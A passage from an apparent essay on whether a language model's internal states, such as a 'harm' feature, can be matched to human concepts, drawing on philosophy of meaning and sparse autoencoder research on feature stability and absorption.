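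## What would make an internal state mean the same as a human word?

Even if an auditor could tell who is harming whom, the word *harm* in a readout might not mean what people mean by it. Suppose the J-lens reads a state as *harm*. The state becomes active when a user talks about poisoning a neighbour, in English or in Spanish. Amplifying it makes the model refuse requests, and ablating it makes the model comply. But when a user asks for the most painful way to trap a fox, the state stays inactive and the model helps.

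Suppose an internal state labelled "harm" responds to harm to people but not to animals. The state could represent the concept HARM (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals), which the model applies with errors, or a narrower concept such as HARM TO PEOPLE. An auditor who trusted the label would expect the model to protect animals too. The two cases may also need different remedies. A model that has HARM may only need to learn more about animals, while a model with the narrower concept could know all about animal suffering and still not count it as harm.

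### Meaning as a place in a network of inferences

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the meaning of a word is its use. A theory of this kind has to specify which uses count, because a hammer and the word "abracadabra" both have uses but no meaning. Wilfrid Sellars proposed use in inference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, his was arguably the first systematic version of the theory. On this view, people who understand "brother" are ready to move from "x is a male sibling" to "x is a brother", and from there to "x has parents". Sellars also described moves from perception into language and from language into action.

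Having a concept takes more than reacting to things. A thermostat reacts to temperature but doesn't understand it. Someone with the concept RED also knows that red things are coloured and that something red isn't blue.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, applied the idea to states inside the head. A state's conceptual role is the part of its causal role that bears on inference or decision. For example, "→" means "if ... then" when "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL", together with "FELIX IS A CAT", tends to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". Together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it should tend to produce "FELIX IS NOT A CAT". This describes the role without mentioning meaning, so researchers could in principle look for it in a network.

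Gilbert Harman, another founder of the theory, includes a concept's connections to the outside world in its role, whereas Block's roles stop at the surface of the body. For Harman, a concept is RED partly because it is involved in seeing red objects, and a concept is DANGER partly because of how it affects action. On his version, the refusals that the *harm* state causes would be part of that state's meaning.

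### Can text alone supply the roles?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models have meaning in roughly this sense. They were responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus has never seen the things they talk about, so its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it find a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean.

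Piantadosi and Hill object that this assumes meaning depends on reference. They argue that reference is only one aspect of a concept's role, and that it matters for some concepts but not others. People would accept a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for very large packages, although they have never considered such stamps, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them, because the change in the concept of payment carried over to stamps.

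They argue that text can teach these roles because human concepts produced it, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment that supports this. Patel and Pavlick gave small grids of zeros containing a single 1 to GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After examples that covered only northerly and easterly positions, it could also name southerly and westerly ones. It succeeded even when Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched their usual directions, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. GPT-3 seems to have already learned how the directions relate to each other and to have needed only a few examples to apply them to the grids.

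The claim most relevant to auditors is that meaning lies in how a model's internal states relate to each other, so its architecture, training data and training objective can't settle what the model means. Its ability to converse well can't settle this either. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a machine that Block imagined in 1981, which converses as well as a person by looking up replies that a huge team wrote in advance. The machine would give the right replies, but nothing inside it would play the role of a concept.

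Piantadosi and Hill nevertheless rely largely on tasks that models do well and on similarities between the models' word vectors and human judgments. Swapping a model's *spider* state for its *ant* state comes closer to the evidence their theory needs, because it shows how the model's inferences change with the state.

On their account, the *harm* state already has part of the meaning of "harm", and links to animals would add to that meaning. They compare it to "water", which meant something before anyone knew about H₂O and gained meaning afterwards. Whether the state is HARM would then be a matter of degree.

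### Association or inference?

Millière and Buckner doubt that the correlations a model learns from predicting text amount to the inferential roles Block had in mind. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in, and word vectors are based on this idea. But "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors can be close together even though being hot implies not being cold. One therefore can't tell from closeness alone which inferences a model would draw.

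The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes transitions that depend on particular contents from those that follow a general procedure. A model that continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may have learned only that phrase, whereas a logical rule works for any content. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge of the world in other parts of the model can override it. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, so a standard that required purely formal inference would disqualify them too.

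A test with invented words could distinguish association from inference in the *harm* state. In each of two prompts, an auditor tells the model that glorping causes terrible pain and plimming causes mild surprise. The auditor then asks how to glorp a neighbour in the first prompt and how to plim one in the second. Both prompts contain the word "pain", so a state that only responds to nearby vocabulary should be about equally active in both. If the *harm* state is much more active in the first, the model has probably inferred that glorping is harmful.

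The state also has to combine properly with other states. It may well be active both when a nurse asks how to prevent harm and when a nurse asks how to cause it, but it should contribute to a refusal only in the second case. If it causes refusals in both, it works more like SENSITIVE TOPIC than HARM.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that conceptual roles can't combine the way meanings do. Someone may infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" without inferring it from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake". The role of the phrase then doesn't follow from the roles of its words, although its meaning does. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) replies first that only some inferences belong to the meaning, and the one about danger doesn't. His second reply is that the roles of "rattling" and "snake" include what they do in combination. Block admits that the second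 reply makes it trivial for roles to combine. It also does little to help an auditor predict how a model will handle combinations nobody has tried.

### If every link counts, does anyone share a concept?

If every inference counts towards meaning, someone who infers "dangerous" from "tiger" has a different concept of a tiger from someone who doesn't. Any two people who disagree about anything connected with tigers would also have different concepts, and a person's concept would change whenever they learned something new about tigers. Fodor and Lepore pressed this objection, known as holism. For a model, holism would mean that no state ever matched a human word, and that any further training could change the meaning of every state.

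One solution is to count only the inferences that define a concept, but W. V. Quine questioned whether anyone can separate these from ordinary beliefs. Block adds that defining inferences alone may not distinguish concepts. If "is probably able to purr" doesn't count, "cat" and "dog" could have the same role. Other philosophers propose counting the rules that explain the rest of a word's use, or the inferences that people find compelling without further justification.

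Block prefers to measure similarity of meaning along many dimensions instead of classing meanings as the same or different. He compares this to decision theory, which replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that measuring similarity would require counting the inferences that two people share, but two inferences are the same only if they use the same concepts. The philosopher Aydede likewise argues that meaning inside the head is either destructively holistic or impossible to compare between people. Comparing the pattern of links across two whole systems, without first pairing up their concepts, might avoid this problem.

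Under strict holism, every inference counts toward a concept's meaning, so the model's *harm* state is a different concept from HARM. But every person's concept of harm would also differ from everyone else's, so this result doesn't help an auditor. If only some inferences count, the answer depends on whether "animals can be harmed" is part of the meaning of "harm" or only a belief about animals. People who think that crabs feel nothing still seem to have the concept of harm but apply it to fewer creatures, and the model might be doing the same.

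On the similarity account, the state's meaning is fairly close to HARM and even closer to HARM TO PEOPLE. To measure this, an auditor could list inferences that people draw about harm, such as from injury to harm or from harm to a duty to help, and test which ones the state supports for people, animals and property. The auditor still has to decide how much each inference matters. The missing link to animals matters far more in a model that will run a farm than in one that writes tax software.

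### A mistake or a different meaning?

People draw wrong inferences and misapply words, so the role a concept actually plays includes mistakes. Block discusses a puzzle from Saul Kripke about someone who answers 5 when asked for 57 + 65. We can't tell from their answers alone whether they made a mistake in addition or use "+" to mean another function, which agrees with addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers. If they mean the other function, their answer is right.

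One proposal looks at how people correct themselves. Someone who means addition should withdraw a wrong sum after counting again. Critics reply that two people who mean different functions could be disposed to correct themselves in the same way. Another proposal describes an idealized role without the errors, much as the law of free fall ignores air resistance, but someone has to decide what counts as an error. A third tradition defines meaning by the inferences people *ought* to draw, which builds a standard into the theory, but it's unclear what would set that standard for a model.

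The proposal about correction at least suggests a test. An auditor could tell the model that foxes feel pain as people do, then repeat the question about the trap. If the state becomes active and the model refuses, that is evidence that the state means HARM and that the model hadn't known this about foxes. If the model agrees about the pain but the state stays inactive, the state is more likely to mean HARM TO PEOPLE. The auditor has to measure the state as well as the answer, because a model may agree with whatever it is told. Even a clear result would not remove Kripke's doubt, since a model with some third concept might respond the same way.

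### What the state tracks and what training selected it for

The theories so far start from what a state does inside a system. Another family starts from its connection to the world. On informational theories, smoke carries information about fire, and an internal state can represent something by carrying information about it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this with mutual information:

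*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*)

Here *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the state *R*, and *H*(*R* | *z*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the feature *z* is present. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 500 are harmless, 400 would harm people and 100 would harm animals, and that the *harm* state is active for exactly the 400 that would harm people. The state carries 0.97 bits of information about harm to people but only 0.61 bits about harm in general. If a state means whatever it carries the most information about, the *harm* state means HARM TO PEOPLE.

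That theory has trouble explaining how a state could ever be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the standard example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. On a simple causal theory, the state's content is FLY-OR-BEE, so the frog never makes a mistake. Fodor tried to solve this with an asymmetry. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a painted mule can trigger someone's concept ZEBRA only because zebras trigger it, while zebras would trigger it even if no painted mules existed. That would explain why a *harm* state might activate when a programmer asks how to kill a computer process. It doesn't help with the fox, because harm to animals doesn't trigger the state. Fodor's theory therefore also seems to favour HARM TO PEOPLE.

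A model that learns from text has only an indirect connection to harm. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this need not matter, since cats, for example, cause people to write about cats, and that text affects the model. They also note that a barometer reading represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, and a fall in air pressure causes both.

Teleosemantics explains how a state can be in error by appealing to the state's function. A toad has a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Evolution favoured toads with this state because it helped them catch flies. What the state was selected to do determines what it represents, and the state is in error when it fails to do that. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar kind of selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors. They don't think it matters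 that changes to the weights, unlike mutations, aren't random.

It is harder to say what training selects for. Next-token prediction rewards states that help predict text, but this may not give those states the function of tracking anything beyond text. Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's proposal that posttraining can give them this function, because it rewards answers for being right about the world.

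On this theory, what the *harm* state means depends on how the model was trained. If human raters marked down answers that helped users hurt animals, and the state contributed to refusals because it tracked harm in this broad sense, it could mean HARM even though it fails in the case of the fox. If the raters only saw cases about people, its function is probably narrower. If they rewarded refusals of anything that sounded violent, its function might be to detect violent language. Two models with identical activations could therefore have states with different meanings. The auditor would need the rating instructions, the examples that raters saw and preferably versions of the model saved during training. Only the developer is likely to have most of these.

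Millière and Buckner describe a further test for errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe reads the subject as plural from the activations, then change the activations to the value for singular. If the verb becomes singular, the wrong internal value probably caused the mistake. An auditor could activate the *harm* state during the request about the fox. If the model then refuses, the state's absence probably explains why the model helped. But a state that means HARM TO PEOPLE would also pass this test, because activating it causes refusals whatever it means. Millière and Buckner point out that the test only works once a theory has defined what counts as correct.

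Refusals may also be a poor guide to meaning. Yetman requires a representation to carry information the system can use and to be part of the mechanism that produces robust behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't have to succeed. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with a reversed compass will keep getting lost, but still has a map of Toronto. By the same reasoning, a model that used its *harm* state to choose the most harmful option would represent harm just as well as one that refused. Harman's theory treats effects on action as part of a concept, so under that theory such a model might have a different concept. Yetman's approach suits an auditor better, because the word *harm* should mean the same in a readout whether the model avoids harm or seeks it.

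### Twin Earth and borrowed words

Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. A person on Earth and their exact duplicate on Twin Earth have the same internal states, yet one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. If Putnam is right, examining internal states alone cannot fully determine what they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this for "water" while denying that it matters for every word.

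Harm probably has no hidden chemistry, so Tyler Burge's social version of the argument is more relevant. A patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints. His own use of the word doesn't fix its meaning, since he relies on people who know more.

People can refer to Aristotle even if most of what they believe about him is false, because their use of the name goes back to him through other speakers. Models might borrow meanings in the same way. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argued that a model's words can refer to things in the world if the model counts as part of a linguistic community whose words have the right history. One objection is that speakers must intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and models may have no intentions. Koch replies that a model's design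 can take the place of this intention, because it makes the model continue the usage in its training data. Pepp argues that simply repeating a name can be enough.

If a model belongs to the community in this sense, its word "harm" covers foxes even when the model leaves them out, and leaving them out is an error. But this conclusion applies to the word the model writes, while auditors read its internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this difference with someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. Whether the sentences mean anything is a separate question from what the speaker thinks.

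Someone can think in one dialect and speak in another while understanding both. Block gives the example of a traveller who moves to a place where people have exchanged the meanings of "chair" and "chase". The traveller learns to say "chair" for chasing but continues to think in the old dialect. The J-lens names a state after the word that the state disposes the model to say, so it would label the traveller's thought about chasing *chair*. The word is usually a good clue to what the state means, but the two don't necessarily have the same meaning.

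To test whether the *harm* state itself changes to match human usage, an auditor could tell the model that veterinary law counts painful trapping as harm, without adding any facts about what foxes feel. If the state then became active for similar requests about other animals, that would suggest that human usage had corrected the model's concept. The auditor should also try a false definition, such as one that counts painting a fence as harm. If the model follows both definitions equally, it may only be following the prompt.

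### Block's two factors

Block combines the two families of theories by dividing meaning into two factors. Narrow meaning is conceptual role, inside the head, and wide meaning is the connection to things in the world. When Block says "I am in danger of being run over", his sentence concerns the same person and the same danger as "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". But if he has forgotten who he is, only the first will make him jump aside. The two sentences share their wide meaning but differ in narrow meaning, whereas the twins' thoughts about "water" share only their narrow meaning.

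In Block's theory, meaning has two factors, conceptual role and truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore asked what connects them, and whether a sentence could have the conceptual role of "water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that nothing in his theory rules this out, and that the question arises for anyone who accepts both inferences and truth conditions. He does think that a name's conceptual role determines whether it refers through its history or through a description, but not which person it refers to. Harman uses only conceptual role, which he extends to include objects, experts and past speakers. Block suspects that the difference between the two theories is only verbal.

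On the two-factor view, the *harm* state can have the narrow meaning HARM TO PEOPLE and still refer to harm in general, if the model's training or its deference to human usage gives the state that reference. To predict what the model will do next, an auditor should rely on the narrow meaning, because a model that doesn't connect foxes with harm will help with the trap whatever the state refers to. The state's reference, or wide meaning, matters for deciding whether the model has misapplied its own concept or correctly applied a narrower one.

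An auditor can therefore report that the state is active for harm to people and inactive for harm to animals before deciding which concept it is. If every test involved people alive today, even "harm to people" would go beyond the evidence, because the state might also be inactive for harm to people not yet born.

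## Does a model have one definite set of concepts?

The tests on the *harm* state rested on the assumption that the model has one such state. A dictionary between model concepts and human ones needs entries on both sides, and the model's side may not be divided into entries. One method might find a single direction for harm while another finds separate directions for injury, poisoning and fraud, and both could describe the same activations equally well. The J-lens avoids this question by taking its list of words from the tokenizer. Researchers who want the model's own list mostly use sparse autoencoders, which learn directions from the activations.

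### More concepts than dimensions

The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to each other. The model presumably distinguishes far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by letting the directions overlap slightly. An activation *x* is then a sum

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

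where there are many more concept directions *f* than dimensions, but almost all the amounts *a* are zero at any one time. Because few concepts are active together, the overlaps cause little confusion. One consequence is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one at a time doesn't work.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder computes a strength *z* for each entry in a long list, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*, where each *d* is a learned direction and *b* is a constant vector. In the basic version, training minimizes

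loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ), with every *z* ≥ 0

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes using many entries. The researcher chooses λ and the length of the list. TopK, a popular variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest entries. A person, or more often another language model, then labels each entry based on texts that activate it.

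Nothing in this loss refers to concepts. Researchers hope that the most economical description of the activations is also the one the model uses, but this can't work in at least one case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an autoencoder that only has to rebuild activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. If every harmful request in the data concerned people, for example, no amount of training would reliably separate harm from harm to people.

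### Longer lists split some entries and merge others

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method finds a unique, complete list of indivisible parts. They trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 entries on GPT-2 small, then moved entries from longer lists into shorter ones. Some additions reduced the reconstruction error, so the shorter list had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-entry list had an entry for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-entry list had nothing similar.

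Other entries only duplicated what was already there. Some were finer versions of a single old entry, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Others resembled several old entries at once, as if the longer list had merged them.

Merging two concepts into one entry can lower the loss. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A short list could have six entries and use two of them, *blue* and *square*, for a blue square. A longer list could have nine entries, one for each combination, and use only one. If *blue* and *square* are at right angles and each has strength 1, the two separate entries add 2λ to the loss, whereas a single *blue square* entry of strength √2 adds about 1.4λ. The longer list therefore has a lower loss, but it has no entry for *blue* or *square*, the two concepts that a person would consider basic.

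Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. *Einstein* may still be a real unit, since people have a concept of Einstein and can also describe him as a famous German scientist.

The pieces closely resembled entries from autoencoders of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. This is the better evidence, and it suggests that the long list contains combinations of the short list's entries.

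### Entries with holes in them

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more troublesome effect in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One entry seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most tokens that do, but it was inactive on "short", which had its own entry.

Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *q* the direction for "short". The activation at "short" contains *p* + *q*. One list could store *p* and *q* and rebuild this activation perfectly by using both. Another could store *p* and *p* + *q* and rebuild it perfectly with *p* + *q* alone. Training favours the second list because it needs only one entry here instead of two, and the specific entry for "short" has then absorbed the general one for "starts with S".

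In Gemma, the "short" entry contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the entry made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but this effect disappeared once the researchers removed that component. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other groups. Changing the length of the list or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

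Absorption could also explain why the *harm* state stays inactive when a user asks how to trap a fox. If an auditor found that state with a sparse autoencoder, the model might still represent the request as harmful, but through the autoencoder's entry for *trapping animals*, which has absorbed the harm direction. The auditor could check this with a linear probe for harm, because a probe reads the whole activation. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, a probe recognized first letters on tokens where the autoencoder's entry failed.

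### The same data, a different list

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and the starting point affects the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched the entries one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. For autoencoders with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were. Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings, so each run had missed some concepts that another run found.

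Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that about 52% of entries reappeared in nearly every run, while about 10% reappeared in almost none. Removing some of the stable entries worsened the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

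The unstable entries were also less random than they look. They lay in a smaller region of the activation space, and this region was much the same from run to run. The autoencoders seem to divide up the same region differently, much as two surveyors can describe the same field with different pairs of axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries matter little, but they measured this on ordinary text, where unstable entries were active less than half as often as stable ones. A concept that matters only when the model has a chance to sabotage something would also be rare in ordinary text, so an auditor should be careful about relying on this finding.

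Autoencoders trained on more data have more matching entries, but the improvement is slow. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one, but only 2% of its entries matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

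Researchers have also changed the training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the disagreement between seeds to the encoder and decoder learning independently, and reports better agreement on Gemma 2 2B. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best strengths for each activation. Matched directions then had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across two image models and two small language models, only 1.9% better than the best existing method. Agreement on the strengths improved by 13.3%.

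Agreement between seeds also doesn't settle how finely to divide concepts. In one image model, a *golden retriever* entry in Choi and colleagues' short list corresponded to six entries in a longer one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles.

### How much do random directions achieve?

An autoencoder that finds a model's real concepts should do much better than one that can hardly learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave autoencoders random directions and required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These constrained autoencoders did about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well the labels predicted when entries were active, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting given concepts with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

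This baseline is only partly random, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with some concept, while two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, one type of autoencoder scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after normal training. Frozen directions still matched the normal score for detecting concepts, so that test provides little evidence about whether a list is the model's own.

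Retraining the autoencoder with different seeds is a better check. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts. Many entries still got labels that scored well, but hardly any were stable across seeds.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common.

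### The case for a definite list

A theory published in October 2026 predicts this last result, which looks like a failure. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the list is essentially unique. No other list can rebuild every activation with fewer than *K* entries each, and any shorter list needs at least 2*K* entries for some activations.

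Their example is a person who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk and coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word that means "without the sidewalk", so they end up needing just as many words.

The *blue square* entry works only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion, so its conflict with the theorem is only apparent. A single direction can't rebuild both an activation with a lot of *blue* and a little *square* and one with the reverse. Whether merging the two is useful therefore depends on how much their relative strengths vary in real activations.

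The theory also predicts that autoencoders find the most common features first and keep them as the list grows. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the entries in a list of 4,096 had a match in every longer list, up to 131,072. General entries that disappeared in medium-sized lists sometimes came back in the longest ones. These entries did not disappear when more entries in the shorter lists could be active at once, so some splitting may come from limiting active entries too strictly. Leask and colleagues kept the average number of active entries between 35 and 44 at every size, which may partly explain why they saw so much merging.

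The table compares the main measurements. All of them use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, but the first three rows are stricter because they require a match in both the encoder and the decoder.

| What differed between the lists | Model | Entries that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| 50 or 500 million training tokens (Ghosh and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 29 to 47% |
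| Length of the list (Peng and colleagues) | Two embedding models | 69 to 73% |
| Collection of training texts (Peng and colleagues) | Two embedding models | 26 to 59% |

These results are consistent with a model that has common concepts, which most methods find, and rarer ones whose boundaries depend on the method. They don't show whether the rarer concepts have definite boundaries that better tools would find. The theorem can't be used to settle this, because it assumes that a definite list of concepts exists.

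### Several explanations of one network

Explanations of how a network computes something have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network.

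In such a test, a researcher proposes an algorithm, maps each of its variables to some part of the network's state, and uses activation patching to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network. A sufficiently complicated map can supply the structure that the network lacks. They even got perfect scores on the test with randomly weighted language models, which can't do the task the algorithm describes, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

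Most researchers use linear maps, which leave much less room for this, but they must assume that the network represents its variables linearly. The objection applies less to the swap of *spider* for *ant*, because Gurnee and colleagues did not fit the two vectors to questions about legs.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits a people whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the phrase translated as "the same" could instead mean "belongs to the same rabbit".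 The linguist can always make up for a change in one dictionary entry by changing another.

Quine's linguist also has to decide where one word ends and the next begins, which is close to the task of a sparse autoencoder. The compensating changes carry over too, and Peng and colleagues give them in exact form. Suppose a specific feature *j*, such as *rabbit*, is only ever active together with a general feature *i*, such as *animal*. Then for any number λ,

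*z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ*a*ⱼ = (*z*ᵢ + λ*z*ⱼ)*a*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − λ*a*ᵢ)

Here *z* is the strength of a feature and *a* is its direction. The right side uses a different direction for *rabbit* and corrects for this by changing the strength of *animal*. When λ is positive, the same features are active on the same texts on both sides. When λ is −1 and the two strengths are equal, the strength of *animal* drops to zero, which is absorption.

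Quine's linguist can only watch and ask, but a researcher can change one of a model's internal states and leave everything else as it was. Millière and Buckner explain that this matters because, on the interventionist view of causation, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* while holding other things fixed would change *Y*. A direction that only correlates with rabbits in the data should fail this test, so interventions can eliminate many candidate lists of concepts that observation can't.

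Interventions can't always determine which of the remaining lists is correct. Adding *p* + *q* to an activation has the same effect whether a researcher's list treats that sum as one entry or two. Interventions can establish what each vector does, but the division into entries may still be a matter of convenience. Quine held a similar view of translation. He thought that even all the physical facts about a speaker would not settle how to translate their words.

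### Does an auditor need a unique list?

Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whichever list suits the task, and an auditor can reasonably take the same view. If two lists lead to the same predictions about what a model will do, and about what happens when someone changes its states, it matters little that one has a single entry for *deception* and the other has five for different kinds of lie.

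But the lists have to agree on the cases the audit is about, and average scores don't guarantee that. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, two autoencoders rebuild activations about equally well, but the best match for an entry for medical words in one was an entry for mathematical expressions and code in the other.

Agreement in one set of prompts may not carry over to another, either. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used sentences like the one about Mary and John to find entries in GPT-2 small that each responded to one person's name. Removing such an entry weakened the model's preference for that name. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the entries still became active but had much less effect on the answer, while the attention head that contributed most kept nearly all of its effect. With fifteen of the entries removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts,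 so it must also have used information outside them.

Larger units may be more dependable than single entries. Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders found the same regions even where their entries differed, so an auditor could ablate a whole region associated with deception without deciding how to divide it. *PhysSAE* (2026) provides similar evidence from networks that solve physics equations. The entries changed between autoencoder runs, but the measured localization of causal effects stayed stable across networks.

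An auditor who wants to clear a model also can't rely on a missing entry, because the training run may simply have failed to find it. Training more autoencoders reduces that risk slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine of them, about 35% of the entries in a typical list had no match in any of the other eight.

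## Can a model's concepts be matched to human concepts?

An auditor who studies only a model's most common concepts, which most methods find, still has to match each one to a human concept. A label chosen from example texts may be too broad, as with the *harm* state. Structural matching ignores labels and compares how concepts relate to each other in the model with how they relate for people. For both, *dog* should be close to *wolf* and far from *teapot*. If enough of these relations agree, they may determine which state matches which human concept.

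### Comparing distances

Suppose we have *n* concepts on each side. The distances between human concepts could come from people's similarity ratings, and those between model concepts from the activations. A pairing π assigns a model state π(*i*) to each human concept *i*. With both sets of distances on the same scale, the best pairing is the one that minimizes

mismatch(π) = Σ [ *D*ₕ(*i*, *j*) − *D*ₘ(π(*i*), π(*j*)) ]²

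where *D*ₕ is the human distance, *D*ₘ is the model's, and the sum covers every pair of concepts. Four concepts allow 24 pairings, and ten allow more than 3.6 million.

The idea of comparing distances came out of a dispute about meaning in neural networks. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a state's meaning depends on its position in the network's activation space. Fodor and Lepore objected that positions in two networks are comparable only if their dimensions mean the same thing, which left the problem of matching meanings across networks unsolved. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the distances between states in one network can be compared with those in another, even if we don't know what the dimensions mean and the networks have different numbers of them.

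In one study, small networks learned to sort colour samples into five categories, using four different encodings of the light. Distances in networks with the same encoding correlated above 0.87, and distances in networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 for three of the four encodings. But all the networks had learned the same five labels, and those three encodings were already correlated before training, so some agreement was to be expected.

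In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) doubted that similar geometry gives similar content. Two people might agree on how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but if one of them also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles, it is unclear whether they share the concept ROCK. Things are also always similar in some respect, and it can matter which one. A landscape with a tiger in it looks much like the same landscape without one, even though only the first is dangerous. This matters to auditors because a model's concept of consent could match ours in nearly every relation but differ in the one that decides a case.

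Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had produced each activation, so they measured the fit of a known pairing. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tried to find the pairing from the distances alone. Their program gives every possible pair a strength *C* between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. For two systems of *n* concepts, the support for pairing concept *q* with concept *x* is

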